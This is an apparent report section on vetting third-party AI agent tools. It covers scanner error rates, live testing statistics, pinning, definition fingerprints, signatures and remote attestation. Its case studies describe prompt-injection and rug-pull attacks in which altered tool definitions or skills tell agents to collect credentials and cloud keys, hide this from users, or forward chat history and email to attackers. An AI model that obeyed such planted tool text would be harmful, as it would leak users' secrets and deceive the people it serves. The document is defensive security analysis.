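Even when malicious code is present in the files, most of a scanner's alerts may be false. Suppose a catalogue has 10,000 tools, of which 0.5% are malicious, and a scanner detects 90% of the malicious tools but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 45 of the 50 malicious tools and about 498 of the 9,950 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its roughly 543 alerts are correct.

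If p is the share of tools that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alert is true is:

P(malicious | alert) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

A clean result is more informative in this example. Five of the 9,457 tools that the scanner passes are malicious, so a pass lowers the chance that a tool is malicious from 0.5% to about 0.05%.

Scanners' measured error rates vary a great deal. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested four detectors that marketplaces use and two that they don't. Skill-vetter, a community tool, performed best overall, missing 7.0% of malicious skills and flagging 6.3% of benign ones. The researchers ran it with web access switched off, so it could not open linked pages. Cisco's scanner, combined with a language model, missed fewer malicious skills (4.9%) but flagged 17.8% of benign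 ones.

Other studies report very different results for Cisco's scanner. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), the default version caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones. In one *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) test, a local version flagged 0.4% of benign skills but caught 6.5% of malicious ones. The studies used different skills and settings. *The Devil Wears Markdown*, for example, set the number of alerts that counted as a detection by testing the scanner on a separate set of skills.

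The table applies these rates to the hypothetical catalogue of 10,000 tools with 50 malicious ones, rounded to whole tools.

| Source of the rates | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Malicious tools missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothetical scanner | 45 | 498 | 8% | 5 |
| skill-vetter, in Yang and colleagues | 47 | 627 | 7% | 3 |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model, in Yang and colleagues | 48 | 1,771 | 3% | 2 |
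| Cisco's default scanner, in *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 46 | 5,473 | 1% | 4 |
| Cisco's local scanner, in *MaliciousSkillBench* | 3 | 40 | 8% | 47 |

The scanners in the first and last rows have the same share of true alerts, but one misses five malicious tools and the other misses 47. A reviewer therefore needs to know both the share of alerts that are true and the share of malicious tools that the scanner misses, preferably for the version and settings that the marketplace uses.

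Yang and colleagues traced many false alarms to detectors that flag a sensitive operation, such as reading a password, without considering whether the skill needs it. *MalTool* (2026) reports that existing detectors had limited success against tools with malicious code inside their packages. Two of its authors also read 200 real-world tools that a combination of scanners had flagged, and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

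Workloft, a small firm, had the same problem with its own tools. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe running SkillSpector, without its language model, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They set aside thousands of repeated alerts about bundled packages and read the remaining 276 high or critical findings. None identified a malicious item, though seven correctly pointed to risky settings or habits. They then planted ten malicious skills of their own, and the scanner blocked nine. It rated the tenth, which sent data to a remote server, only medium. At the same setting, the scanner would have blocked 41 of the firm's 107 harmless items, so Workloft has a person review whatever it blocks.

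The share of malicious tools also differs between collections. Yang and colleagues cite a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%, though their own stricter check upheld only 95 of those. Koc and colleagues report that the security firm Koi Research found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%, early in 2026, during a wave of attacks on ClawHub. With the hypothetical scanner, about 3% of alerts would be true in the first collection and 71% in the second. A reviewer who learns that a marketplace is under attack should take alerts about its tools much more seriously, even if the scanner hasn't changed.

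The same formula applies to the flight-delay server. Suppose dishonest companies publish the same files as honest ones and misbehave only on the server. A scanner that reads the files will then flag both groups equally often, so d equals f and the formula reduces to p. If 0.5% of the companies were dishonest, the office manager should put the chance that this one is dishonest at 0.5% both before and after the scan, whether the tool passed or failed.

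## Testing the live service, and what a clean test proves

Scanning the wrapper cannot distinguish an honest flight-delay company from a dishonest one, but calling the server may. If the server returns a false delay or a reply containing an instruction during a test, the tester has evidence they could not get from the wrapper's four lines of code.

### How to run a live test

The tester first needs an isolated, disposable environment, such as a virtual machine, that holds no real secrets. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), a study of malicious agent skills, puts fake project files and non-working credentials on each test machine and limits its memory, network access and running time. A flight-delay tool has no reason to open a file of passwords, so if it opens a fake one, the tester has seen suspicious behaviour without exposing any real passwords.

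Before the first call, the tester saves every tool definition the server offers. After each call, the tester saves its arguments, response and time, then requests the definitions again. The sandbox in *The Devil Wears Markdown* also logs the agent's actions, the programs that run, network traffic and file changes. It blocks dangerous steps, such as sending data out, but records the attempts so the researchers can see what a skill would have done.

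Test calls can have real effects, such as sending an email or booking a flight. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore say in *ProbeID* that testers should use only calls that read data or run in a sandbox. The flight-delay tool only looks up information, so the office manager can call it freely.

The tester then compares the record with the tool's stated purpose. The flight-delay wrapper should send a flight number to the company's host and return a delay. Any other host in the record needs an explanation, as does any response text directed at the agent. To check the delays, the tester has to look up the same flights on the airlines' sites at the same time. Reliable sources can differ by a few minutes, so it helps to decide beforehand how large a gap counts as an error.

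A simple script can make these calls and show exactly what the server returns. Running an agent as well shows what a model does with those responses, but the outcome depends on the model. A cautious model may ignore a hostile instruction, and the run will end without harm even though the response was an attack. *From Instructions to Exploits* bases its verdicts on logged events and fixed rules instead of the agent's account. It does not count a refusal or an unfinished run as evidence that a skill is harmless.

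With a remote service, the isolated environment contains only the wrapper. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCPShield* that an MCP client normally receives a tool's response but no record of what the server did to produce it. Someone who hosts the server can add such a record, but the office manager doesn't host it, so no test will show whether the flight-delay company keeps the flight numbers it receives.

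### What a run of clean calls establishes

Suppose a service misbehaves on a share p of calls, each call is independent of the others, and the tester recognises misbehaviour whenever it occurs. The chance that n test calls all look clean is:

P(all clean) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a tool has an independent 1% chance of misbehaving on each call, a tester who makes 20 calls in an afternoon has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of missing the fault.

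The same formula gives an upper limit for p after a clean test. Setting the chance of a clean run to 5% and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. With 300 clean calls, the limit is just under 1%.

| Clean calls | Chance of missing a 1% fault | Upper limit on the fault rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
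| 300 | 4.9% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.30% |

The 95% means that if the true rate of misbehaviour were 1% or more, fewer than one in twenty tests of 300 calls would come back clean. The probability that this company is honest is a different figure, because it also depends on how common dishonest companies are. Suppose again that 0.5% of such companies are dishonest, and that each of those misbehaves on 1% of calls. Twenty clean calls lower the chance that this company is dishonest from 0.5% to 0.41%, and 300 lower it to about 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

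A rate below 1% may still be too high. If the staff look up 2,000 flights a year, a service that answers falsely 0.9% of the time will give them about 18 false answers. An office might tolerate 18 wrong reports about delays, but a single instruction that gets the agent to forward someone's mail could do more damage than all 18.

The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every fault. If the tester notices only a share q, the chance of a clean run becomes (1 − pq)ⁿ. A tester who catches half of the false delays would miss a 1% fault in 22% of 300-call tests, instead of 4.9%. If the company secretly stores the queries, the responses don't change, so q is zero and the test comes out clean however many calls the tester makes.

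### When test calls differ from later use

The most important assumption is that the test calls resemble the calls the agent will make later. If the flight-delay company reports false delays for only one airline, 300 calls about other airlines will not reveal them. The office manager should therefore draw the test flights at random from routes the staff fly.

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on running software. They compared tools with close copies that behaved differently on a known share of inputs, and the rate at which they detected the difference closely matched the formula. In another experiment, two altered tools passed every check because none of the recorded test inputs triggered the changed behaviour. One of the tools accepted only seven distinct test inputs, so there was little more to try.

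If a service answers differently later, or gives other callers different answers, the 1% limit applies only to the answers the tester received. The estimate of one in 4,000 no longer holds either. Suppose every dishonest company behaves well until next spring. Honest and dishonest companies would then be equally likely to pass a test today, so 300 clean calls would leave the chance that a company is dishonest at 0.5%.

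Services often change for ordinary reasons. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the share of remote MCP servers in working order fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Across the versions of the servers it studied, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. *Exposed by Design* found that 193 of 464 servers discovered by searching the public internet were unreachable three days later. Many of these were probably experiments or temporary deployments, so an established company's server should last longer. Even so, a test report can soon go out of date, because the server may have new tools or no longer exist by the following month.

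### Deadbugz: a change after three calls

In August 2026 the security firm Pillar Security reported an MCP server that would have seemed harmless in a very short test (Fogel, 2026, *Deadbugz*). Its two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it, worked normally at first. After a client had made three tool calls, the server returned altered tool definitions and prompt templates the next time the client requested them. The new text told the agent to look for credentials, such as keys to cloud accounts, and to hide this from the user.

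The server's operator tried to get it into other people's software projects. On 10 August, a single GitHub account opened 23 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's files) in 74 minutes. When Pillar reviewed them, no project had merged any. Maintainers or the account holder had closed 19, and four were still open.

Seventeen of the pull requests added the remote server's address to a configuration file. Four pointed to a Python file in a hidden folder on the user's own machine, and the other two proposed entries in directories or lists. A maintainer reviewing one of the configuration changes saw an address or a file path but none of the server's code. The hidden folder might have seemed suspicious, but the remote address belonged to what looked like an ordinary office tool.

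The server's source code, which the same account had published, was much more informative. Pillar found both the three-call condition and the malicious text there. Anyone who had found and read that source could have rejected the server without calling it. Pillar also sent the live server harmless text requests and confirmed that it behaved as the source indicated. But the operator did not need to publish the code, and if it had stayed private, reviewers would have had to rely on a live test.

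The formula for clean calls does not fit this case, because the calls were not independent. The change could not be seen before the third call, but requesting the definitions again after that call would have revealed it every time. Fogel reports changes to definitions and prompt templates but none to the tool responses, so a tester who looked only at responses might have recorded 300 clean calls. The tester should therefore request the definitions again after each call. An application could also compare fingerprints of the definitions, and Fogel recommends asking the user to approve the tool again when its definitions change.

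An existing automated test might have missed Deadbugz. *Exposed by Design* describes a program that tested 414 remote servers without relying on their source code. The program requests a server's tool list, waits 30 seconds or makes one call, then requests the list again. One call would have been too few to expose Deadbugz. The program also compares only each tool's name and a hash of its schema, so it may overlook a change confined to a description. The study reports signs of "tool poisoning" on 47 servers, but that category includes both definitions that changed and ones that looked suspicious from the start, so the figure doesn't show how common such changes are. The accuracy of the program's alerts had not yet been measured.

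Brief tests may miss much conditional behaviour in agent skills too. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), which Yang and colleagues cite, confirmed 157 malicious skills. Another 4,130 looked suspicious in its static scan but did nothing malicious during a 60-second sandbox run. Two researchers examined a random 413 of these and judged that 93.2% were malware whose triggering conditions the run had not met. If that share held for all 4,130, about 3,850 would be malware of this kind, some 25 times the number the study confirmed.

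That estimate is uncertain because it relies on the researchers' reading of the files rather than on observed harm. Yang and colleagues' stricter check also rejected many of the confirmed cases, so the standard for calling a skill malicious may have been loose. The researchers could at least read each skill to see what the sandbox had missed, but nobody outside the company running a private server could make even this rough estimate.

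### Connor: comparing each step with the tool's purpose

Some detectors automate the comparison between what a tool is supposed to do and what it does. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, present one called Connor, which checks MCP servers in several stages:

1. It examines the command that starts the server for signs of an attack.
2. A language model reads each tool's description and arguments and writes down the tool's legitimate purpose. It separates out any instructions aimed at the agent, so that they can't make harmful behaviour look intended.
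3. Another model call produces ordinary user requests that should lead an agent to use the tool. An agent carries them out in a simulated application with 13 built-in tools, such as ones for reading files and running commands.
4. After each step, Connor identifies which of the server's functions ran, summarises the relevant code, and compares the behaviour with the tool's purpose. It then allows the step, issues a warning or blocks the server.

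Connor keeps the record of earlier steps because steps that look acceptable separately can be harmful together. For example, a tool might read a credential in one step and contact an outside server in the next. Huang and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.0, an old model, as the agent that uses the tools, because attacks had succeeded against it most often. An agent that is more likely to follow a hidden instruction is more likely to expose it. GPT-5, also an old model now, makes the judgements.

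The researchers tested Connor on 134 malicious servers (114 they had written themselves and 20 from earlier research) and 130 harmless servers from public marketplaces. They ran three other detectors on the same servers for comparison, then ran all four on another 1,672 marketplace servers. In the table, the false-alarm counts for the other three detectors are calculated from their published precision and recall.

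| Detector | Malicious servers detected, of 134 | Harmless servers flagged, of 130 | Alerts on 1,672 marketplace servers | Alerts confirmed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor | 91.1% | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 91.0% | about 27 | 165 | 2 |
| MCPScan (Ant Group) | 69.4% | about 31 | 577 | 2 |
| MCP-Scan (Invariant Labs) | 58.2% | about 51 | 212 | 0 |

AI-Infra-Guard detected nearly the same share of malicious servers as Connor, but Connor raised fewer false alarms. It flagged 1.5% of the harmless servers, compared with about 21% for AI-Infra-Guard. On the marketplace servers, Connor left a person nine alerts to check, while AI-Infra-Guard left 165.

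Only two of those nine alerts were correct, compared with 98.4% of Connor's alerts in the first test, where about half of the servers were malicious. Several false alarms occurred when a tool failed to run and the agent tried a workaround, such as downloading a missing component itself. The trial also does not show how many malicious servers all four detectors missed.

Connor did less well on malicious servers from other researchers' earlier work, missing 9 of 20. Huang and colleagues explain that eight of these were outside its scope, because Connor is meant to stop attacks that compromise the user's system. That scope excludes servers that deliberately return false information, such as invented stock prices or a fixed weather report, and would also exclude one that reported a false flight delay. Connor may issue a warning for such a server, but the evaluation counted only blocks as detections.

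### Why Connor does not cover the flight-delay server

Connor is built for servers that run on the user's machine, and it needs their source code. It links each observed action to a file and line, then analyses the code there. When Huang and colleagues removed the component that summarises code, the share of malicious servers Connor detected fell from 91.1% to 28.4%. The remaining components had access to the tool's inputs and outputs and the agent's actions, but to little of what happened inside the server.

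The 28.4% figure shows how much of Connor's success comes from reading code. It isn't an estimate for remote services, because the trial used local servers, many of them built to attack the machine they ran on. If the office manager ran Connor on a local version of the flight-delay tool, it could trace the four lines as far as the request to the company's server. It would then have to assess the reply without any information about how the company produced it.

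*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adds a controlled experiment to the testing of agent skills. It runs the same task with and without the skill, both in an ordinary environment and in one with an added decoy, such as a credential that the task doesn't require. If the agent takes an action even without the skill, the skill did not cause it. Any other action counts against the skill only if the agent completed it and the skill's stated purpose does not call for it.

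SkillSentry detected 96.1% of harmful skills in one collection and wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless ones. Cisco's scanner, used with a language model, detected 97.0% but wrongly flagged 53.7%. In a second collection, SkillSentry detected 94.7% with 2.3% false alarms, while skill-vetter detected 98.7% with 3.9%. When a run fails to reach the suspected behaviour, SkillSentry reports the test as "unresolved", which is more accurate than calling the skill safe. But it tests only suspicions raised by the skill's files, so it may have nothing to test if the harmful part exists only on a server.

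MCPShield, a system by Zhou and colleagues, tests a server's tools with made-up data before use, monitors the running server's files and network connections, and later checks for drift in its behaviour. The researchers tried it on servers that replace a harmless tool with a harmful one after approval. The test before use caught between 2.4% and 55% of these, depending on which of six language models ran the system. Adding the two later stages raised the total to between 78.5% and 97.5%.

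Those totals would be encouraging for a server the user hosts, though some of the models also rejected many harmless servers, with false-alarm rates ranging from 2.4% to 29.4%. With a remote server, the user can't monitor files or connections on the provider's machine. For five of the six models, that monitoring caught more of the changing tools than either of the other two stages did. Zhou and colleagues studied only self-hosted servers and left better support for remote ones to future work.

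### Repeating the test after approval

A user can check whether a service still answers as it used to without seeing its source code. When the user approves a tool, ProbeID, a method by Chen and colleagues, stores the tool's responses to up to 512 test inputs. Later it resends a random selection of those inputs and compares the new responses with the old ones, ignoring fields that should change, such as timestamps.

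In one experiment, researchers replaced tools with altered versions. For eight tools whose changes the stored inputs could reveal, the replacement passed a check for exact equality 15.4% of the time with 8 calls, 0.6% with 32, and never with 64 or more. The check raised no false alarms on 67 unchanged tools.

The researchers then gave an agent 16 tasks that used altered tools. Without the check, the agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of the tasks. With the check, this still happened in nine tasks. The benchmark scored every task as successful in both conditions, so a user who judged the tools by whether the agent finished its work would have noticed nothing wrong.

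A tool's responses can change for harmless reasons. Chen and colleagues pinned the package versions of 16 real MCP servers and repeatedly tested 59 of their tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses. Three gave legitimately updated weather information, one recommended pages of Amazon's documentation, and three produced error messages in a new form after a reinstallation brought in a different version of a supporting library. The researchers found no evidence of an attack in any of the seven.

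ProbeID also relies on the service's answers being true at approval, because it stores them as the standard for later checks. Even if they were true, a flight delay reported correctly at nine o'clock may be wrong by ten. Comparing today's responses with yesterday's can therefore show whether the format has changed, but not whether today's delays are correct.

The office manager could instead pick five of the staff's real lookups at random each week and compare them with the airlines' own sites, which would give 260 comparisons in a year. If all of them agreed, the rate of false delays in that year's lookups was probably below about 1.1%, by the same 95% standard. These checks use the answers employees received, so nobody has to assume that test calls resemble real ones. An error could still reach an employee before the next check found it.

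## Holding the approved tool fixed with pins, fingerprints and signatures

Suppose that the flight-delay wrapper has passed its review and the server has answered correctly in tests. The office manager now wants the staff to go on using the tool that the reviewer approved. Some parts of the tool are easier to hold fixed than others. The server's reply S_t(x) depends on two things that can change separately:

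S_t(x) = P_t(x, d_t)

P_t is the program on the server at time t, and d_t is everything else that affects the answer, such as the server's settings, its table of departure times and the feed from the aviation service. A pin can fix the wrapper, w. A fingerprint can reveal a change in the tool definition, and attestation, if the provider offers it, can identify P_t. The office manager can't fix d_t and wouldn't want to, because a flight-delay tool with frozen data would be useless.

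### Pinning a package and its dependencies

A pin ties an installation to one exact package version or commit. Without one, an installer usually takes the newest version it can find. Red Hat (2026) describes the risk in an August guide to Claude Code plugins, which are bundles that can include skills, commands and scripts. Anyone who reruns an unpinned installation gets whatever is then on the repository's default branch, so one malicious commit reaches everyone who installs afterwards.

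A thorough package pin takes three steps:

1. The reviewer reads one exact version of the package, say 1.4.2, and records its number.
2. An installer works out which other packages that version needs, and which packages those need in turn. It writes the exact version and hash of each one into a lock file.
3. Every later installation follows the lock file. The installer hashes each file it downloads and stops if a hash does not match.

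Many people stop after the first step. The version number identifies only one package, and the installer can still install new versions of the packages it depends on. The flight-delay wrapper, for example, imports the `requests` library, which needs several packages of its own. Pinning the wrapper's version fixes its four lines of code but not the libraries that carry out the request.

A commit pin does the same job for files that come straight from a Git repository. Git identifies each commit by a hash that depends on its files and history, so changing a file changes the hash. The installer still has to check that the files it received belong to the commit it requested.

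Pins block fixes as well as malicious updates, so someone has to update them from time to time. The security firm Bishop Fox advises organisations to review a package again before updating the pinned version. Docker, which runs a catalogue of MCP servers, puts each proposed pin change in its own pull request. Two AI coding agents examine the new code, and a person makes the final decision.

### postmark-mcp: a harmful change in a new version

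A case from September 2025 shows what a pin can do when the harmful code is in the package. The package postmark-mcp was an MCP server on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. According to The Hacker News (2025), it copied an official Postmark library of the same name. Postmark said in a security notice that it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm.

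The impostor package built up trust over 15 versions before version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, began sending a blind copy of users' emails to an outside address. According to SC Media, Koi Security, the firm that reported the attack, found none of this code in the earlier versions. On 26 September, the package appeared in OSV, a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, as *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

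Anyone who compared version 1.0.16 with the one before it could have seen the added recipient. Users who had pinned the previous version would have been safe until they moved the pin, and a review at that point could have caught the change. If the developer had put the email-sending code on a remote server instead, the same change would have produced no new version to compare.

A fingerprint of the tool definition might not have helped, because a developer can add a recipient in the code that sends the email without changing the tool's name, description or arguments. The agent would ask to email one person and receive the usual confirmation. Koi Security complains that people install tools written by strangers, which can send email in the user's name, and that the agent then uses them hundreds of times a day without questioning an extra recipient.

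Pinning also depends on choosing a safe version. Someone who first installed the package on 20 September and pinned version 1.0.16 would have kept the harmful code. The developer later deleted the package from npm, which stopped new installations but did not remove copies from users' machines. A dependency inventory that recorded who controlled the package might have prevented the problem earlier by showing that the publisher was not Postmark.

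Attackers have used the same delay with agent skills. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on a campaign that the security firm Zenity Labs had found on skills.sh. The attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies did nothing harmful until they had gained many downloads. The attackers then added instructions telling agents to collect passwords and cloud keys and send them out.

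One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. This is not a count of users, and Zenity could not say how many people the attack had harmed. The researchers also found hundreds of empty packages with reserved names, which they believe the attackers were keeping for later. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity had identified, but users who had already installed them had to delete their own copies.

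The attackers changed the skills themselves, so a user who had saved the approved folder could have found the new instructions by comparing it with the current one. This would not have worked for AIR's landing-page skill, because the harmful text was on a linked page.

### Plugin4Shell: coding agents that did not check the pin

A commit pin protects users only if the software that installs the files enforces it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes a flaw in four popular coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned commit of a plugin but never checked that it had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit the way Git looks up names to make the agent install different code. The agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

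The attacker needed only control of the repository, even if the marketplace's records were correct and the reviewer had read every line of the pinned commit. *Plugin4Shell* (Digital Matters, 2026) lists three ways this could happen: the author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default, according to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), so a plugin that was harmless when installed could become harmful without any action by the user.

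The fix described in *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) adds only one step. After fetching the files, the agent checks which commit they actually belong to and stops if it is not the pinned one. AIR told all four vendors about the flaw in June 2026, and their responses differed.

| Coding agent | Vendor's response by late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
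| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No reported fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google said it would not fix the program, which it is retiring |

An administrator could easily have missed the fixes. Digital Matters found no mention of the new check in the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179, though OpenAI's changelog does mention it. On 18 September, the flaw still had no CVE number, which companies use to track known security problems, and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. At the time, GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line program described pinned plugins as unaffected by later branch changes.

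AIR, which sells vetted add-ons, says its customers were not affected. The changes Anthropic and OpenAI made support its account of the flaw. AIR also argues that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem, because the agent on the user's machine decides which files to install. An office that relies on commit pins should therefore find out whether its agent checks them and which version introduced the check.

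### Corelight's tests: pinned servers with changing dependencies

Pins can also fail when the installer works as designed. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports on tests by the network security company Corelight. An administrator's workstation was set to run one fixed release of an MCP server. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit.

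The workstation's AI assistants started their servers with uvx, a launcher that fetches a Python package and runs it. Each configuration entry named an exact release or commit, and one of the servers, a community project, came with a lock file containing hashes. But uvx ignored the lock file and used the package's own list of dependencies, which allowed newer versions. Each time uvx rebuilt that server's environment, it selected about 60 packages afresh from PyPI, the public registry for Python.

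One server started 162 times in a week. Most of these starts reused an earlier environment, but the launcher still built a new one about every two days. That matters because a hijacked package may stay online for only minutes or hours before someone removes it. Suppose a harmful release of one dependency is available for six hours, and a workstation rebuilds its environment once every 48 hours at a random time. The chance that it picks up the harmful release is:

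6 / 48 = 12.5%

If an office has ten such workstations that rebuild independently, the chance that at least one picks it up is 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74%. A complete lock file would reduce that chance to zero for workstations that had already installed the server, as long as the launcher used the lock file.

Corelight was concerned about the access the changed packages would have had, though it did not find that any of them were malicious. In one week, the servers on the workstation made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Code in any dependency would have run with the same access.

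The company also looked at 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every launch or at every install or build. The sample was not random, so that proportion may not hold for MCP servers in general. James Lagermann, who ran the tests, reported the findings to the maintainers or the services that share the servers. One vendor is repackaging its server as a result.

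Corelight then tried a stricter method on five servers. It pinned each one to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, started it directly instead of through the launcher, and switched off update checks. The servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and each time the list of installed packages matched the one from the day of installation.

But frozen software gets old. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have chosen that day, and some of these affected security. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known weaknesses every night and updates them the next morning if he finds any. A small office could not do that for every tool, but it could check the lock file automatically and ask for a new review when the check finds a serious flaw.

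### Fingerprints of tool definitions

With a remote MCP server, the definition is not in any file that the user can pin. The application receives it from the server and can receive a different one later. A fingerprint, which is a hash of the definition stored at approval, lets the application notice the difference. The calculation needs only a few lines:

```python
def fingerprint(definition: dict) -> str:
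    text = json.dumps(definition, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

The second line writes the definition as text with its fields in a fixed order, so that a harmless change of order does not cause an alarm. The third turns that text into a hash of 64 characters. If the provider adds one sentence to the description or one argument for the traveller's name, the hash will be different. The application uses it as follows:

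1. When the user approves the server, the application stores a fingerprint of every tool definition, along with the full text.
2. Each time the server sends its list of tools, the application calculates the fingerprints again before it shows anything to the model.
3. If a fingerprint differs, or the list contains a new tool, the application holds back that definition and shows a person the old and new text.
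4. The model receives the new definition only if the person approves it.

The application needs the full text because a hash can show that something changed but not what. It must hold back new tools as well as altered ones, since a hostile description can steer an agent even if nobody calls the tool. Deadbugz also altered its prompt templates, so templates need their own fingerprints. Servers can offer different tools to different accounts, so a fingerprint from the reviewer's account may not match what an employee receives.

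Fingerprints would catch an attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025, which Fogel cites as a forerunner of Deadbugz. The firm's tool looked harmless at first, but later changed its description so that the agent used a separate, trusted WhatsApp tool to send the user's chat history to an attacker. The new description would have produced a different hash from the approved one.

MCP leaves this protection and any renewed approval to the application. A malicious server can withhold the notification that its tools have changed, so the application has to compare the definitions itself.

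A "rug pull" is a change that a provider makes to a tool after the user has approved it. In *MCP rug-pull attack worries mount* (Mello, 2026), the researcher Nasser Ali Alzahrani points out that MCP gives tool definitions no version number or hash, and that applications keep no copy of what the user approved. Dan Graves of WitnessAI, which sells AI security products, says that makers of MCP applications have built approval steps that "check once and never look again". He doesn't name any products, so his remark is not evidence about a particular application. An office can test its own application by connecting it to a harmless server, changing one tool description and seeing whether the application asks for approval again.

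Providers often change their tools for good reasons, as when the Zscaler connector gained 122 tools at once. If every change needs approval, people who see warnings every day may start to accept them without reading. Fogel suggests a narrower rule, in which a changed tool needs new approval before it can influence sensitive actions such as reading credentials or sending email. This rule would interrupt people less often, but the application would have to track which actions a changed description might have influenced.

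A fingerprint of a tool's definition does not cover the tool's responses. The flight-delay server could report every flight as on time, or add an instruction to its reply, and the definition would still match its fingerprint. Riyaz Walikar of the security firm Appsecco says in Mello's article that a tool can also send data to an outside address and still return a normal response.

### Signed definitions and the ETDI proposal

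A fingerprint check compares a tool's definition with the one the user first approved. If someone had already tampered with that first definition, every later check will accept the altered version. A digital signature can help detect this tampering. The provider signs the definition with a private key and publishes the matching public key. The application uses the public key to check that the definition came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

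The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), proposed in 2025 and cited in Fogel's report, adds version numbers to this idea. Under ETDI, a provider signs each definition together with its version and the permissions the tool needs. If the definition changes, the provider must issue a new version and signature, and the application asks the user for approval again. ETDI can also use OAuth, a common standard for granting access to online services, so that an identity service vouches for the provider.

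Molecule AI, which makes a platform for agents, has announced a similar plan. Tool authors would sign the name, description and argument list of each tool. The platform would check the signature, store a hash of the argument list, and refuse to connect if that hash had changed since the last verified session. Molecule AI describes this as a long-term measure, and for now it tells users to inspect each plugin's information file and avoid unknown authors.

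A signature from Postmark would have distinguished its tool from the impostor's if users knew to expect one and had the right public key. Otherwise the impostor could have signed the fake package with its own key. Signatures also don't make a provider honest. If the flight-delay company wanted to collect travellers' names, it could add the argument, raise the version number and sign the new definition. The office manager would learn of the change and know who had made it, but would still have to read it and decide whether to accept it.

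### Attestation that a server runs a particular program

Pins, fingerprints and signed definitions all leave the server's program free to change. Remote attestation is the one control that addresses it directly. It requires a server with special hardware, and a check usually runs in this order:

1. The provider builds the server's program and publishes the hash that the hardware should report for it.
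2. When the server starts, the hardware measures the software it loads.
3. The user's application sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs this number, the measurement and a key for the connection.
4. The application checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches the approved program.
5. It sends the flight number only over a connection that uses the signed key.

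The random number stops a provider from replaying an old, valid answer after replacing the program. The key in the third step ties the result to the connection, so the provider can't have one machine pass the check and another answer the request. If the provider installed a new program, the measurement would change, and the application could refuse to send anything until someone had reviewed the new program.

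The hash is useful only if someone has linked it to code they have examined. If the company publishes its source, a reviewer can build the program and check whether the hashes match, but this works only if the build process always gives identical output. If the company keeps the source secret, the user has to trust an auditor who has read it, as *Attestable Audit* proposes.

Cloud providers already sell machines with the necessary hardware, and Apple uses attestation in its Private Cloud Compute service. But MCP does not supply it for tools, and Graves says the protocol cannot verify integrity after the first exchange between application and server. A provider would therefore have to add attestation separately, and the user's application would need extra code to check it. The office manager should ask whether the flight-delay company offers attestation, but a small company selling a simple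 lookup service is unlikely to.

"Attestation" can also mean something much weaker. *MCP04:2025*, from the security non-profit OWASP, advises organisations to require signed attestations from suppliers. Such an attestation may only be the supplier's statement that it followed certain practices. It can help establish responsibility if something goes wrong, but an application can't use it to check which program is answering today, as it could with a hardware measurement.

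Even a perfect hardware measurement does not constrain d_t. For example, the approved program could contain a setting that the operator can switch on later. Unless the measurement includes that setting, the hash will stay the same when it is switched on.

### Applying the controls to the flight-delay tool

| Control | What it fixes or checks | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Version pin | The version of one package | The packages it depends on, and the remote service |
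| Lock file with hashes | The files of every listed package | Anything the tool fetches while running, and the remote service |
| Commit pin that the installer checks | The files in one commit | Packages and pages outside the repository, and the remote service |
| Fingerprint | Whether a tool definition matches the approved one | The server's program and the tool's responses |
| Signed definition | Who issued a definition, and whether anyone else altered it | What the provider signs next, and the tool's responses |
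| Remote attestation | Which program the server is running | Data, unmeasured settings and outside feeds |

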